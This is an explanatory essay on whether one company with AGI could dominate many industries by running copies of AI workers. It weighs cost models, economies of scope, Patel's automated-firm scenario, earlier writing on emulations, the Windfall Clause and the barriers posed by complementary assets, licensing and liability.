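# Could one company with AGI disrupt many industries at once? The argument from copied AI workers

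## What is being claimed

A trained AI system is a very large file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies as they can pay for computers to run them on. Each running copy does one stream of work. Suppose a company has a system that works as well as a good tax accountant: it reads a client's papers, asks about missing ones, fills in the return and answers the tax office's letters. A firm of human accountants would need years to find and train ten thousand more people of that quality, while the company could run ten thousand copies tomorrow, if it could get the computing power, and switch most of them off when the filing season ended.

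If the same system is also a good lawyer, engineer and analyst, it seems the company could do in law and engineering what it did in tax, and in the same month. This is the basis for the idea that one company could disrupt many industries at once. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, raises the most extreme version, in which a single conglomerate takes over the entire economy.

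The argument depends on an AI system that can do many kinds of work, since one that only did tax, however well, would disrupt only accounting. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though people disagree about how capable it must be. Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind use a fairly low standard in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI. Their "minimal AGI" matches the average human in skill and in working with others, but need not beat the best human at everything. The argument about industries requires a more capable system, one that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled human can do, because a client who pays for tax advice wants better than average.

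### Breadth, timing and ownership

The idea bundles together three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One claim, about breadth, is that AI changes many industries. It is the easiest to accept, since it requires only a general system and businesses willing to use it.

Another claim is that the changes will arrive within the same few years. This is a stronger claim. A general system becomes available to every profession on the day of its release, but a hospital and an advertising agency will not adopt it at the same speed, and the system may be good at bookkeeping well before it is good at structural engineering.

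The last claim is that a single company brings about the changes and keeps the gains. The changes could be broad and fast without this being true. Electricity changed nearly every industry, but the companies that supplied it ended up with thin margins while most of the value went to the businesses that used it, as Narayanan and Kapur point out in *Up the Stack*, an essay on who will profit from AI.

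Narayanan and Kapur distinguish value creation (how much better off a technology makes its users) from value capture (how much of that value its makers keep). The ownership claim is therefore two claims, one about each. A company could supply the AI accountants, lawyers and engineers for the whole economy and still earn little if it had to sell their work at close to cost.

AI could also change many industries by making companies smaller. A two-person tax practice that rents a hundred AI accountants for the spring can take clients from a national firm. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how new technology has often lowered barriers to entry and has often given leading companies advantages of size that newcomers cannot match. AI does both at once. People who worry about AI also tend to treat disruption across industries and concentration of power as separate matters. Dario Amodei, the chief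 executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of job losses as more industries adopt AI and, separately, of concentrated wealth and power, according to Fortune (2026).

Still, copying provides a mechanism for the ownership claim. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) observes that a human worker can hold about one job at a time, while a successful AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own) can take any number of them. It compares software, which costs little to reproduce and is often dominated by a few companies, with cars and furniture, which cost a lot to reproduce and have less potential for monopoly. If skilled labour becomes as cheap to reproduce as software, it is reasonable to expect concentration, though how much depends on the costs.

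### What a worker costs when it can be copied

An AI worker has two costs. The first is the training cost, the large sum paid once to produce the system. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Amodei has said so few companies make leading models because this cost is so large. It puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together at almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025.

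The running cost, which engineers call inference cost, is the cost of the computing that a copy uses while it works. Salapa (2026), in *kw-bench*, gives a feel for the sums. The test case is an invented bicycle group that has to recompute five years of value-added tax from the raw extracts of three generations of accounting software, a job that takes a team of specialists weeks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, running in the company's own coding tool, found the amount owed exactly, in 25 minutes and for $5.89. (That is the price a customer pays. It stands in for the running cost, which only the AI company knows.)

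Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more unit, here one more AI worker or one more hour of its work. To add an accountant, the human firm pays a recruiter's fee and another salary, while the AI company pays only the running cost because it has already paid for the training.

Write F for the training cost, r for the cost of running one copy for a year, and n for the number of copies. The whole workforce costs F + rn. Divide by n, and the average cost of a worker is

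F/n + r.

As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero, so the average falls towards r, not zero. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but each copy has to run on a computer to do any work, and the ten-millionth copy needs as much computing as the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that training the system costs $1 billion, a better system replaces it after a year, and $20,000 of computing does one accountant's work for that year.

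| Copies (n) | Share of training cost (F/n) | Running cost (r) | Average cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| 50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| 10,000,000 | $100 | $20,000 | $20,100 |

If a human accountant costs $100,000 a year, the ten thousand AI accountants in the opening example cost more than the humans they would replace. The company would need 12,500 copies to break even, and it may not find enough tax work for that many. But if the same system can also staff four other professions with ten thousand copies each, the training cost is spread over 50,000 workers, and each costs $40,000 a year.

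That example involves two standard ideas from economics. Economies of scale are falling costs per unit as a company makes more of the same thing, as when the training bill is spread over more AI tax accountants. Economies of scope are savings from making different things in one company instead of in separate ones. For example, a passenger airline can carry parcels in the hold more cheaply than a separate parcel airline could. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two ways in which AI might produce economies of scope. What a system learns in one field may carry over to others, and AI may make it cheaper to combine many different abilities in one firm. The cost argument depends on economies of scope to extend from one industry to many.

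In the bottom rows of the table, a company with ten million copies has ten times the workforce of a rival with one million, but its workers are only about 4% cheaper. An AI company's cost advantage over a human firm depends on the gap between r and a salary, which could be enormous. But size soon stops helping much against another AI company with a similar r, at least through lower costs per worker. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that size also helps through data. Copies produce data as they work, the data can improve the system, and every copy gets the improvement at once. If that effect is strong, r and the quality of the work would depend on size, and the simple formula would understate the largest company's advantage.

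### What does not come with the copy

Skilled work draws on tacit knowledge, know-how that people cannot fully put into words. A senior tax adviser may sense that a deduction will trigger an audit without being able to state the rule behind the hunch. Hadfield and Koh cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we "know more than we can tell", and they treat tacit knowledge as one of the limits on human firms, where knowledge passes slowly from person to person.

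Tacit knowledge can hurt or help a company of copies. If nobody wrote the adviser's hunch down, it may not have been in the system's training data, and then all ten thousand copies lack it. But if the system does learn it, for example from the results of thousands of audits, the company can give it to every copy, whereas an accountancy firm can't copy what its best partner knows to the rest of its staff.

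Besides skilled work, a business needs what economists call complementary assets: customers, data, licences, reputation, equipment and distribution. A tax practice has returning clients, a name they trust with their bank statements, and insurance against mistakes. A drug company has laboratories and trial results. Incumbents, the companies already established in an industry, hold most of these assets, and running more copies of an AI does not produce them. AI companies face this problem even in software, the field closest to their own. Narayanan and Kapur note that when OpenAI and Anthropic try to sell more than bare models, they meet larger rivals, especially Microsoft, that already have sales channels and long relationships with business customers.

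### Renting out workers or competing with their employers

The owner of the ten thousand AI accountants can earn money from them in two ways. It can rent them to existing accountancy firms, which keep their clients, or it can open its own tax practice and compete with those firms. Semafor's business column *Liz's view* asks whether AI companies would make more money by helping the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell draft contracts, the architects Gensler draw up plans and Pfizer discover drugs, or by "simply doing all that themselves".

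Whether an AI company is renting or competing depends on whom the final client pays. An AI product for lawyers takes business from other makers of legal software, such as the start-up Harvey, but this counts as renting because the law firm buys the product and still bills the client. If people who need a contract checked go to the AI company instead of a lawyer, the company is competing with law firms.

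The claims about breadth, timing and ownership depend on which route the owner takes. An owner that rents out its AI workers to incumbents can reach many industries quickly, because the incumbents already have the complementary assets. Those assets also let the incumbents survive and keep some of the gain. An owner that competes with them collects the whole fee, but it has to build or buy the clients, licences and equipment for each industry it enters.

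A company can also sell access to its AI while competing with the businesses that buy it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a provider that does this by running a rival application, which gives it a motive to serve those customers badly. A company could go further and stop selling its best models, using them only in its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* treats this as a serious possibility. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed that approach.

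### Where the technology stands

By late 2026, AI does part of a tax accountant's work. Wolters Kluwer, Thomson Reuters and the start-up Black Ore have all launched AI that prepares a return for a human to review, according to The Professions Cloud's *AI Now Prepares the Return* (2026). *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests AI on the returns of 55 invented American taxpayers, where it has to notice what information is missing and ask for it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result in 81.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on a stricter measure, getting every checked field right in 64.0% of cases. In July 2025, the best models could complete less than a third of the returns in *TaxCalcBench* (2025), an easier test that supplied all the information at the start.

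Outside tax, AI systems are also strong and improving fast, but short of AGI in the sense used above. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that works on loosely defined engineering problems for days and can direct more than a thousand subordinate agents. It scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version. Companies already sell agents as something close to staff. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* lists recent launches by Google and Microsoft, along with personal assistants from Anthropic (from $20 a month) and OpenAI (from $100 a month).

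People who agree on nearly all of this still disagree about what a company with AGI could do. Some hold that once computing is the only cost of skilled work, the company that owns the best system can enter every industry and has little reason to leave any to others. Others answer that businesses can already hire many skilled people and have not taken over the economy, and that tacit knowledge and complementary assets would limit a company staffed by AI copies as they limit other companies. Still others expect wide and perhaps sudden disruption, but from several companies, because rivals have similar systems and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose maker has published its trained parameters.

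## The case that copied workers let one company enter every industry

Those who expect one company to enter every industry begin with how ordinary companies grow. A hospital group that wants a second heart clinic has to find a second team of surgeons, and a law firm whose best partner is fully booked turns clients away. Neither can copy its best person. A company with AGI could. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

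1. Skilled labour is the scarce input in most industries. Companies would do more, and do it better, if they could get more excellent people.
2. The owner of a trained AI system can copy it with its skill intact, including the tacit knowledge that experts cannot write down.
3. Each copy costs only the computing it uses.
4. One training bill serves every copy, so it pays to train the system far more deeply than anyone could train a person.
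5. The same company can therefore staff any industry.
6. It can staff many industries at once, because a copy working in one takes no expert away from another.

Premises 5 and 6 are conclusions drawn from the first four and the assumption that the system is general. Later sections test each step separately. Some people reject premise 1 because they think businesses often lack customers, licences or equipment rather than skill. Premise 2 depends on whether copies can do expert work in each field, and premises 3 and 4 depend on what the computing costs. The limits on managing so many copies and the record of earlier companies outside their own industries bear on premises 5 and 6.

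None of the six premises is about rivals. If a second company has an equally good system, all six apply to that company too. So the premises show at most that a company could enter every industry. Showing that it would have those industries to itself takes a further argument.

### Copying people, teams and managers

Dwarkesh Patel makes the fullest case in an essay published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in January 2025. He developed it with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Patel says that people who expect human-level AI tend to picture everyone having a very smart assistant that works around the clock, and overlook what AIs could do together because they are digital. He assumes AGI exists and imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI.

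He first imagines Google with a million AI software engineers, each with the skill, judgement and tacit knowledge of Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of its most admired engineers. Because the cost of training is spread across all the copies, Google could give each one more knowledge than a human could acquire before retirement: the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field, decades of business case studies and a close knowledge of every system the company runs.

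The argument also applies to teams. Some small groups have achieved far more than one would expect from their members' individual talents. Patel's examples include the early staff of SpaceX and the "PayPal Mafia", the PayPal veterans who went on to start other companies. A company with AGI could copy such a team whole and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. This may help it enter many industries more than copying individuals would, since a new business needs people who work well together. Nobody can make a hundred Elon Musks, give each $100 million and send each into a different industry, but Patel thinks a company could do roughly that with an AI equivalent.

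Patel expects copying to change management even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers. Patel imagines replacing them all with copies of an AI Pichai that set the strategy for every product, check every code change and answer every customer. He also expects such a company to have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the way employees' goals often differ from the owners'. If he is right, copies of one chief executive could closely manage a bank and a shipyard at the same time, which no human chief executive can do.

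The last step is merging. A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would send out smaller specialised copies and take back what they had learned from customers and engineering decisions. It might do this by reading written summaries, exchanging the models' internal representations or editing its own parameters directly. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of cars. He thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year running the central AI, because one good strategic decision can be worth billions.

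Merging is the least supported of the four steps. Copying a file is routine, but nobody yet knows how to combine everything that a million copies have learned in different jobs. In a later passage that a reader quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel himself suggests that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. If he is right, a rival with a tenth as many copies would learn most of the same lessons, and the largest company would gain little from its size.

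Patel has also qualified premise 3. The 2025 essay puts the cost of one more copy of a top engineer at "pennies". According to the newsletter Import AI, he now suspects that computing will get more expensive as AI gets smarter. That would be unsurprising, since businesses will pay more for a chip that can do an engineer's work than for one that can only do a clerk's.

### How size could make the workers better

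Spreading the training cost over more copies saves little after the first few million, so large AI companies with the same running cost (r) have almost the same total cost per copy. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, March 2025) gives a reason r might fall as a company grows.

Let T be the computing a company spends on training and I the computing it spends on running copies. The amount of work it gets done is f(T, I). The model makes two assumptions about f:

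- Twice as many copies of the same system do twice the work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
- A company can make up for less training with more computing while the system runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times. If it divides T by x, it has to multiply I by x^c to get the same work done, where c is a positive constant. In symbols, f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

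Now set x equal to T in the second equation. It becomes f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), and by the first assumption that is g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is just a number,

work done is proportional to I × T^c.

Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is exactly 1, a company with twice as many chips as another can use twice as much computing for training and twice as much for running copies. Each piece of work then takes half as much computing as it does at the smaller company, so the bigger company gets four times as much work done. Two AI companies would no longer be evenly matched, because the bigger one would have better workers as well as more of them.

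Epoch AI describes limits to this effect. Companies can usually trade computing power used for training against computing power used for running the model only over a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For any given task, more training probably also stops helping at some point. Once a tax return is correct, more training can't improve it, so the advantage should disappear earlier in bookkeeping than in drug discovery. The calculation also assumes constant prices, although a company that quadrupled the supply of legal work would drive down what it could charge. Even so, the effect is a better reason to expect the largest company to stay ahead than the shared cost of training alone.

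### Why excellent companies do not clone themselves

No company has ever taken over the economy, however good its people, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that one with AGI would. Patel's reply draws on the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Some companies stay much more efficient than their competitors for years, yet the best don't multiply through their own industry and then others until nearly every business descends from one of them. Successful companies tend to get slower as they grow, the businesses they spin off often lack whatever made the parent good, and a college student with no background in the industry occasionally beats them. Branwen finds the troubles of the Medici bank, five hundred years ago, strikingly similar to those of banks today.

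Branwen's explanation comes from evolutionary theory. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they do not replicate. A bacterium divides into nearly identical bacteria, while a company that opens a subsidiary staffs it with different people, who do things differently. Corporations, he writes, are "made of people, not interchangeable easily-copied widgets". By contrast, anyone with the file can copy a program such as AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, and the copy plays as well as the original.

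An AI company could copy its staff and working habits like any other files. If Branwen is right about what has held companies back, the failure of every earlier company to spread across the economy is weak evidence that an AI company would fail too.

That is a clever answer to the sceptic, but it works only if it identifies the main obstacle. The explanation is hedged ("the problem seems to be") and is not tested against others. Perhaps excellent retailers stay out of banking because banks already have the depositors and the licences. If so, a retailer that could copy its staff perfectly would still find banking hard to enter. Exact copying also brings no improvement by itself, since evolution needs variation too. A company of copies would have to keep producing different versions of its teams and closing down the ones that did badly, much as markets do with companies now.

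### Why would there be other firms?

A company that hires a law firm pays for the lawyers' time and for the firm's profit. If it could run its own AI lawyers for the cost of computing, it would save the profit, and it could do the same with accountants, designers and software suppliers. Patel therefore asks why a company would ever pay another firm's mark-up when it could create the workers internally, and why other firms would exist at all. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar question from economics: "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" The standard theory, from the economist Ronald Coase, is that companies grow when managing work internally becomes cheaper relative to buying it from outside. Patel expects AI to make managing work internally much cheaper.

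Patel thinks firms will probably become much larger, but that a single giant one is not inevitable. He says at the top of the essay that he is 25% sure it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. His reason for doubting that one giant firm is inevitable comes from the same essay by Branwen, which contrasts managers' planning with bankruptcy. Managers can plan quickly and cleverly but still be wrong. Bankruptcy is slow and crude. After billions of decisions, a company learns only whether it survived, not which decisions were bad. But a company can't avoid bankruptcy by arguing that its plans were good, so profit and loss act as a check on its planners.

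If an AI company stopped buying anything from outside, its own legal department would do all its legal work, and no client could go elsewhere if the work was poor or the price too high. Headquarters could calculate what the department ought to be worth, but it would have no outside price to check the calculation against. It could make departments compete for money and computing based on their results, which is one of the options Patel considers, but that would bring back part of the market the company had replaced.

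Patel raises two more difficulties. First, the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now, so the principal-agent problem that disappeared inside the company would return, in a worse form, between the company and its owners. Second, if anyone can copy skilled labour, a company's protection will be the knowledge and data specific to its industry. General Motors might run AI engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's driving software and the millions of hours of driving behind it. This second difficulty weakens the case for a single conglomerate more than Patel allows. If such data protects a business, a company with AGI would enter each industry without the protection that established companies already have.

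Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil, who all contributed to the essay, returned to the giant firm in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, this time discussing central planning. Besiroglu gave two reasons why it might work better with AI. Sensors could send their data to one place for processing, whereas people have to process what they observe in their own heads. The planner could also be a far larger model than the workers, while a human chief executive's brain is about the same size as everyone else's. Erdil added that markets exist partly to give people the right incentives, which AIs may not need. But he guessed that central planning is "probably not optimal", and he didn't think anyone had worked the question out in detail. A richer economy is also harder to plan. Patel suggested that today's Apple could perhaps run the economy of ancient Uruk, but not today's world economy.

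The worry has since shifted somewhat, from one company to a few. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host and Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed whether the world's future workforce will belong to "a few companies". That would still concentrate wealth to an extraordinary degree, but the companies could undercut one another's prices.

### Older versions of the argument

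Before language models, people who thought about copied workers mostly imagined copying humans. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what an economy would look like if engineers could scan a human brain and run a working model of it, called an emulation or "em", on a computer. In his scenario, employers train one em for a job and copy it a million times, often along with the rest of its team. Most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. According to a review in Reason, each clan might have billions or even trillions of members.

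Hanson accepts nearly everything in premises 2 to 4, and he expects companies to be larger and better managed than today's, with higher market shares. But no single company owns the economy he describes. Once there are about a thousand different scanned people to choose from, and a thousand useful ways of adjusting them, competition pushes almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost. He notes that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning ems as slaves. An AI company would have the same problem if rivals offered workers as good as its own, because it would have to sell their work at close to cost. Hanson's book shows that one can believe in copied workers without expecting one company to own them, but not that markets would stay competitive, since he mostly assumes they are, partly to keep the analysis simple.

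Carl Shulman had made the case for concentration some years earlier, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He describes groups of related emulations, which he calls superorganisms, whose members are each willing to be deleted for the group's aims. Most of a superorganism's advantages come from that willingness. It can save an emulation at its most alert and start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, which he thinks might multiply productivity several times over. It can try different ways of teaching on thousands or millions of copies, use the best pupils as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Regular deletion also stops the copies' values from drifting apart, so they can trust one another.

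In a competitive market where workers earn barely enough to pay for their computing, even a modest advantage in productivity would let one line of emulations outbid the others for computers. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily come to dominate an unregulated market. He also describes how a superorganism whose members share its aims could limit its numbers to keep its wages from falling, then spend the profit on further improvement. This works only if no rival can supply workers of the same quality, and Shulman refers to superorganisms in the plural, which suggests that there could be rivals. His talk in Oxford the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended his argument to intelligent software in general.

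Hanson was unpersuaded. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that animals and human organisations share values closely on a small scale, within one brain or one team, and much less on a large one. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values, and more cheaply. He also thought that copies adapted to different tasks might not merge easily into one mind, and that the copy with the best average across all tasks might be much worse than a specialist at each one. This is a difficulty for Patel's mega-Sundar, especially in a company that works in many industries, where a copy doing tax returns and a copy running a shipyard would learn little from each other. Hanson granted that copying would make organisations somewhat larger, but saw no reason for them to reach the size of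 a civilisation.

The example of copying Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is also older than Patel's essay. It appears in *The Duplicator*, a 2021 essay by the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. He borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever steps into it. Karnofsky argues that much of the economy revolves around making the most of "scarce human capital", people who are hard to replace and always overbooked. With the machine, copies of Pichai could work at every level of Google and also start new companies. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing, could take up physics and computer science.

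Karnofsky is mainly interested in growth. In his simplest example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods in a year, it takes 10 units to make one more copy of a person, and the people's ideas raise productivity by 5%. The next year there are 110 people producing 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all. More people have more ideas, so growth keeps speeding up, and Karnofsky thinks such an economy could eventually double every year or even every month. But anyone can use his copying machine, so the essay gives no reason to expect one owner to end up with everything.

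Accelerating growth could be such a reason. Two economies growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger one grows faster and its lead widens. In the August 2025 Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson uses this reasoning to examine whether a country could come to dominate world output, and in an appendix he considers whether a company could. He thinks a company doing so is less likely, "but strikingly plausible". His scenario requires AI to automate physical labour as well as cognitive work, which goes well beyond AGI as premise 2 uses the term.

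### Planning for a company that wins

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a contract for this possibility, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The share would rise with the company's profits as a fraction of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when projected world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

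| Profits as a share of world output | Share to give away within this band | Owed on $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe about $488 billion a year. In 2019, a company with a 1% chance of such success could count the promise as costing about $649 million in present value. That is not vastly more than the $447 million that the drug maker Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. The last row covers a company whose profits exceed a tenth of everything the world produces. The row shows how large a winner the proposal had to allow for, but it is not a forecast.

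In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) roughly defined a windfall as an annual profit of at least 1% of world output, and called one "unlikely, but not implausible". In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) similarly treats the radical concentration of the global economy through AGI as a "tail risk", improbable but worth studying.

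The 2020 report cites economies of scope as a reason one company might spread across industries. If skills carry over between neighbouring fields, a company can benefit from keeping the data and work of those fields together. O'Keefe and colleagues add that if skills prove permanently hard to transfer, AI might instead produce a separate monopoly in each industry. AI companies have since put most of their effort into general models, and the model that does best on a tax test is often also among the best at writing software. That makes separate monopolies based on skill less likely, though data specific to an industry could still produce one there.

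## The case that hiring and complementary assets keep such a company in check

Ten thousand accountants at $100,000 each cost a billion dollars a year. Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each make roughly a hundred times that in annual profit. Any of them could staff a national accountancy firm, a law firm and an engineering consultancy without borrowing, and none has done so. Sceptics infer that a shortage of skilled people isn't what keeps rich companies out of other industries. If they are right, an AI that copies skilled people would remove only a minor obstacle.

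These sceptics argue that the real barriers are complementary assets. A company could run a million copies of an excellent lawyer and still have no clients, no right to appear in court and no insurer for its mistakes. Incumbents that already have these things would hire the same human experts as the newcomer and rent AI of much the same quality, so they would keep those advantages and be almost as skilled as the newcomer.

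The claim about hiring is the weakest part of the sceptics' case, but the rest does not depend on it. The claim about complementary assets is much harder to rebut, though it relies heavily on rivals having similar AI.

### Who profits from an invention

The business economist David Teece set out the standard theory of complementary assets in a 1986 paper. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, begins with EMI, a British company that made records, films and electronics. EMI also invented the CAT scanner, which builds up X-ray images of slices through the body. Teece calls the scanner the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973 and had left the business within eight years.

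EMI's CT scanner was much more complicated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and a good repair service. EMI had neither to offer and was slow to see that they mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for reliability. Once the scanner was on the market, they could take it apart and copy its main features. Technicare had passed EMI in market share by 1978, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. EMI's Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries.

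Teece explains such outcomes by how easily rivals can copy an invention and who owns the complementary assets. When a patent or a well-kept secret makes copying hard, the inventor has time to build or buy the assets it lacks. When copying is easy, most of the profit goes to companies that already have the assets, especially assets that fit the invention closely and take years to build. For example, the inventor of a running shoe can hire one of the many factories able to make it, but the inventor of a scanner faces a serious obstacle if it lacks a network of engineers who can repair scanners.

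A lot depends on whether anyone else can make or rent a system about as good as the company's AGI. If nobody can, the company is in the position EMI would have been in if General Electric could never have copied its scanner. It could spend five years winning clients and licences in one industry after another, and its lower costs would pay for the effort. Sceptics who accept that one company could have an unmatchable system therefore lose most of their case, but few of them accept it. Catalini, in *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, argues that AI models are hard to protect and easy for rivals to learn from, which in Teece's terms makes them more like the scanner than like a patented drug. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), wrote that OpenAI had no unique technology.

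A rich inventor could also buy the assets, and Teece thinks it often should. An AI company that wanted hospitals could buy a hospital group, with its doctors, patients and licences. But even one product can need a wide range of assets. Teece's example is the personal computer, which in the 1980s required expertise in chips, displays, disk drives, networking and keyboards, more than any single company could keep up with. A company entering twenty industries would have to make twenty sets of purchases, which would take years even though it could deploy its copies in a week. Sellers would also raise their prices once they saw what it was doing.

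History seems to favour the sceptics. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, observes that the pioneers of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and railways, typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. Catalini gives examples of both. Boulton & Watt controlled their steam engine through patents for decades, yet the industries that used it gained enormous value, and by 1830 cotton goods made up about half the value of Britain's domestic exports. By one set of estimates, American railways earned their owners 3.5% a year in 1890, while the return to society as a whole was 48%.

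These precedents apply better to an AI company that rents out its workers than to one that competes with its customers. A steam engine could power a cotton mill, but it couldn't manage the mill, design the cloth or find buyers. AGI could do much of that work, so the company that owned it would have less need for a mill owner.

Teece's theory can also point towards concentration. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply it to the market for AI models and expect a few large companies to dominate because they control assets that newcomers need, such as computing power, non-public data, and the information users generate as they use a model. They expect start-ups to build applications on top of the leaders' models, much as app makers depend on Apple and Google. Complementary assets protect whoever holds the scarce ones, so if good chips become scarcer than loyal clients,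 the advantage moves from the accountancy firm to the AI company.

### Licences and liability

Accountants, lawyers and doctors hold their professional licences as individuals. They pass examinations, sign their work in their own names and can lose the right to practise. An AI copy cannot hold a licence on those terms. Most American states have also long barred non-lawyers from owning law firms, and many restrict the kinds of company that may employ doctors.

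Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, examine how much of their business the makers of specialist software for accounting, law and medicine can safely hand over to general AI agents. Their answer depends on who has to answer for the work. A client who needs an audit is paying for a conclusion that will stand up, and that takes several things besides good analysis:

- the signature of a licensed professional;
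- procedures that regulators recognise;
- a trail of evidence that would satisfy a regulator or a court;
- the official records that the result has to match.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) calls such things "accountability assets". They matter after the sale, when someone has to defend a decision, whereas most complementary assets help a company sell its product.

Hydari and Muzaffar point out that accountability assets, which let a company stand behind its work, don't transfer between fields. A system for storing audit evidence, for example, is no use in a clinic. A general AI uses the same ability to plan in accounting, law and medicine, but the company has to build up accountability assets separately in each. This limits the economies of scope that the argument from copied workers relies on to get from one industry to many.

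A company can use copies in licensed professions by employing licensed people to check and sign what the copies produce. Suppose an accountant needs half an hour to check a tax return, and the company wants to file two million returns in a season when each accountant has 600 working hours. It would need about 1,700 accountants. A traditional firm would need many more, but the AI company would still have to compete with other firms to recruit them. Some professional work doesn't need a signature, though. Licensing gives incumbents little protection when results are easy to check and someone else can take responsibility for them, as when software sorts invoices.

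Liability is a less certain barrier. A very rich AI company might reassure clients more than a small law firm does, since it could afford to pay for its mistakes. But ten thousand copies of one system may all misread the same rule in the same week. An insurer willing to cover the differing mistakes of ten thousand human accountants may refuse to cover that risk, or charge a great deal for it.

Governments can also change the rules. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft, the economist Tom Cunningham, who used to work at OpenAI, responds to the objection that regulation would slow everything down. He argues that if AI could do all human work, rules would have to hold output much further below its potential than they do today, and the incentives to get around them would become very strong. His AGI can also do physical work, so the pressure on rules would be greater than if AI could do only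 the work of professionals such as lawyers and accountants. He may still be right that some licensing rules would be loosened. But looser rules would help every company that uses AI, including the accountancy firms and hospitals that the old rules protected.

### When the customers are also rivals

An AI company that enters its customers' industries also risks losing them as customers. Catalini compares AI companies to the Pennsylvania Railroad, which in 1876 was the largest freight carrier in the world. Most of its oil traffic came from one customer, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. When the railroad's affiliate Empire Transportation began refining oil, Rockefeller demanded that it stop. Tom Scott, the railroad's head, refused, and Rockefeller moved his oil to rival lines. The Pennsylvania tried to attract other shippers with rebates that sometimes exceeded the freight charge. Then the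 great railroad strike of 1877 emptied the company's treasury, and Standard Oil bought Empire's assets.

Catalini sees AI companies making a similar move into finance, health, law, design and accounting. Each step gives a bank or law firm another reason to switch suppliers, or to run an open-weight model on its own data. The comparison holds as long as customers have an alternative, as Rockefeller did. He would have had to negotiate with the Pennsylvania if it had owned the only railway out of the oil fields.

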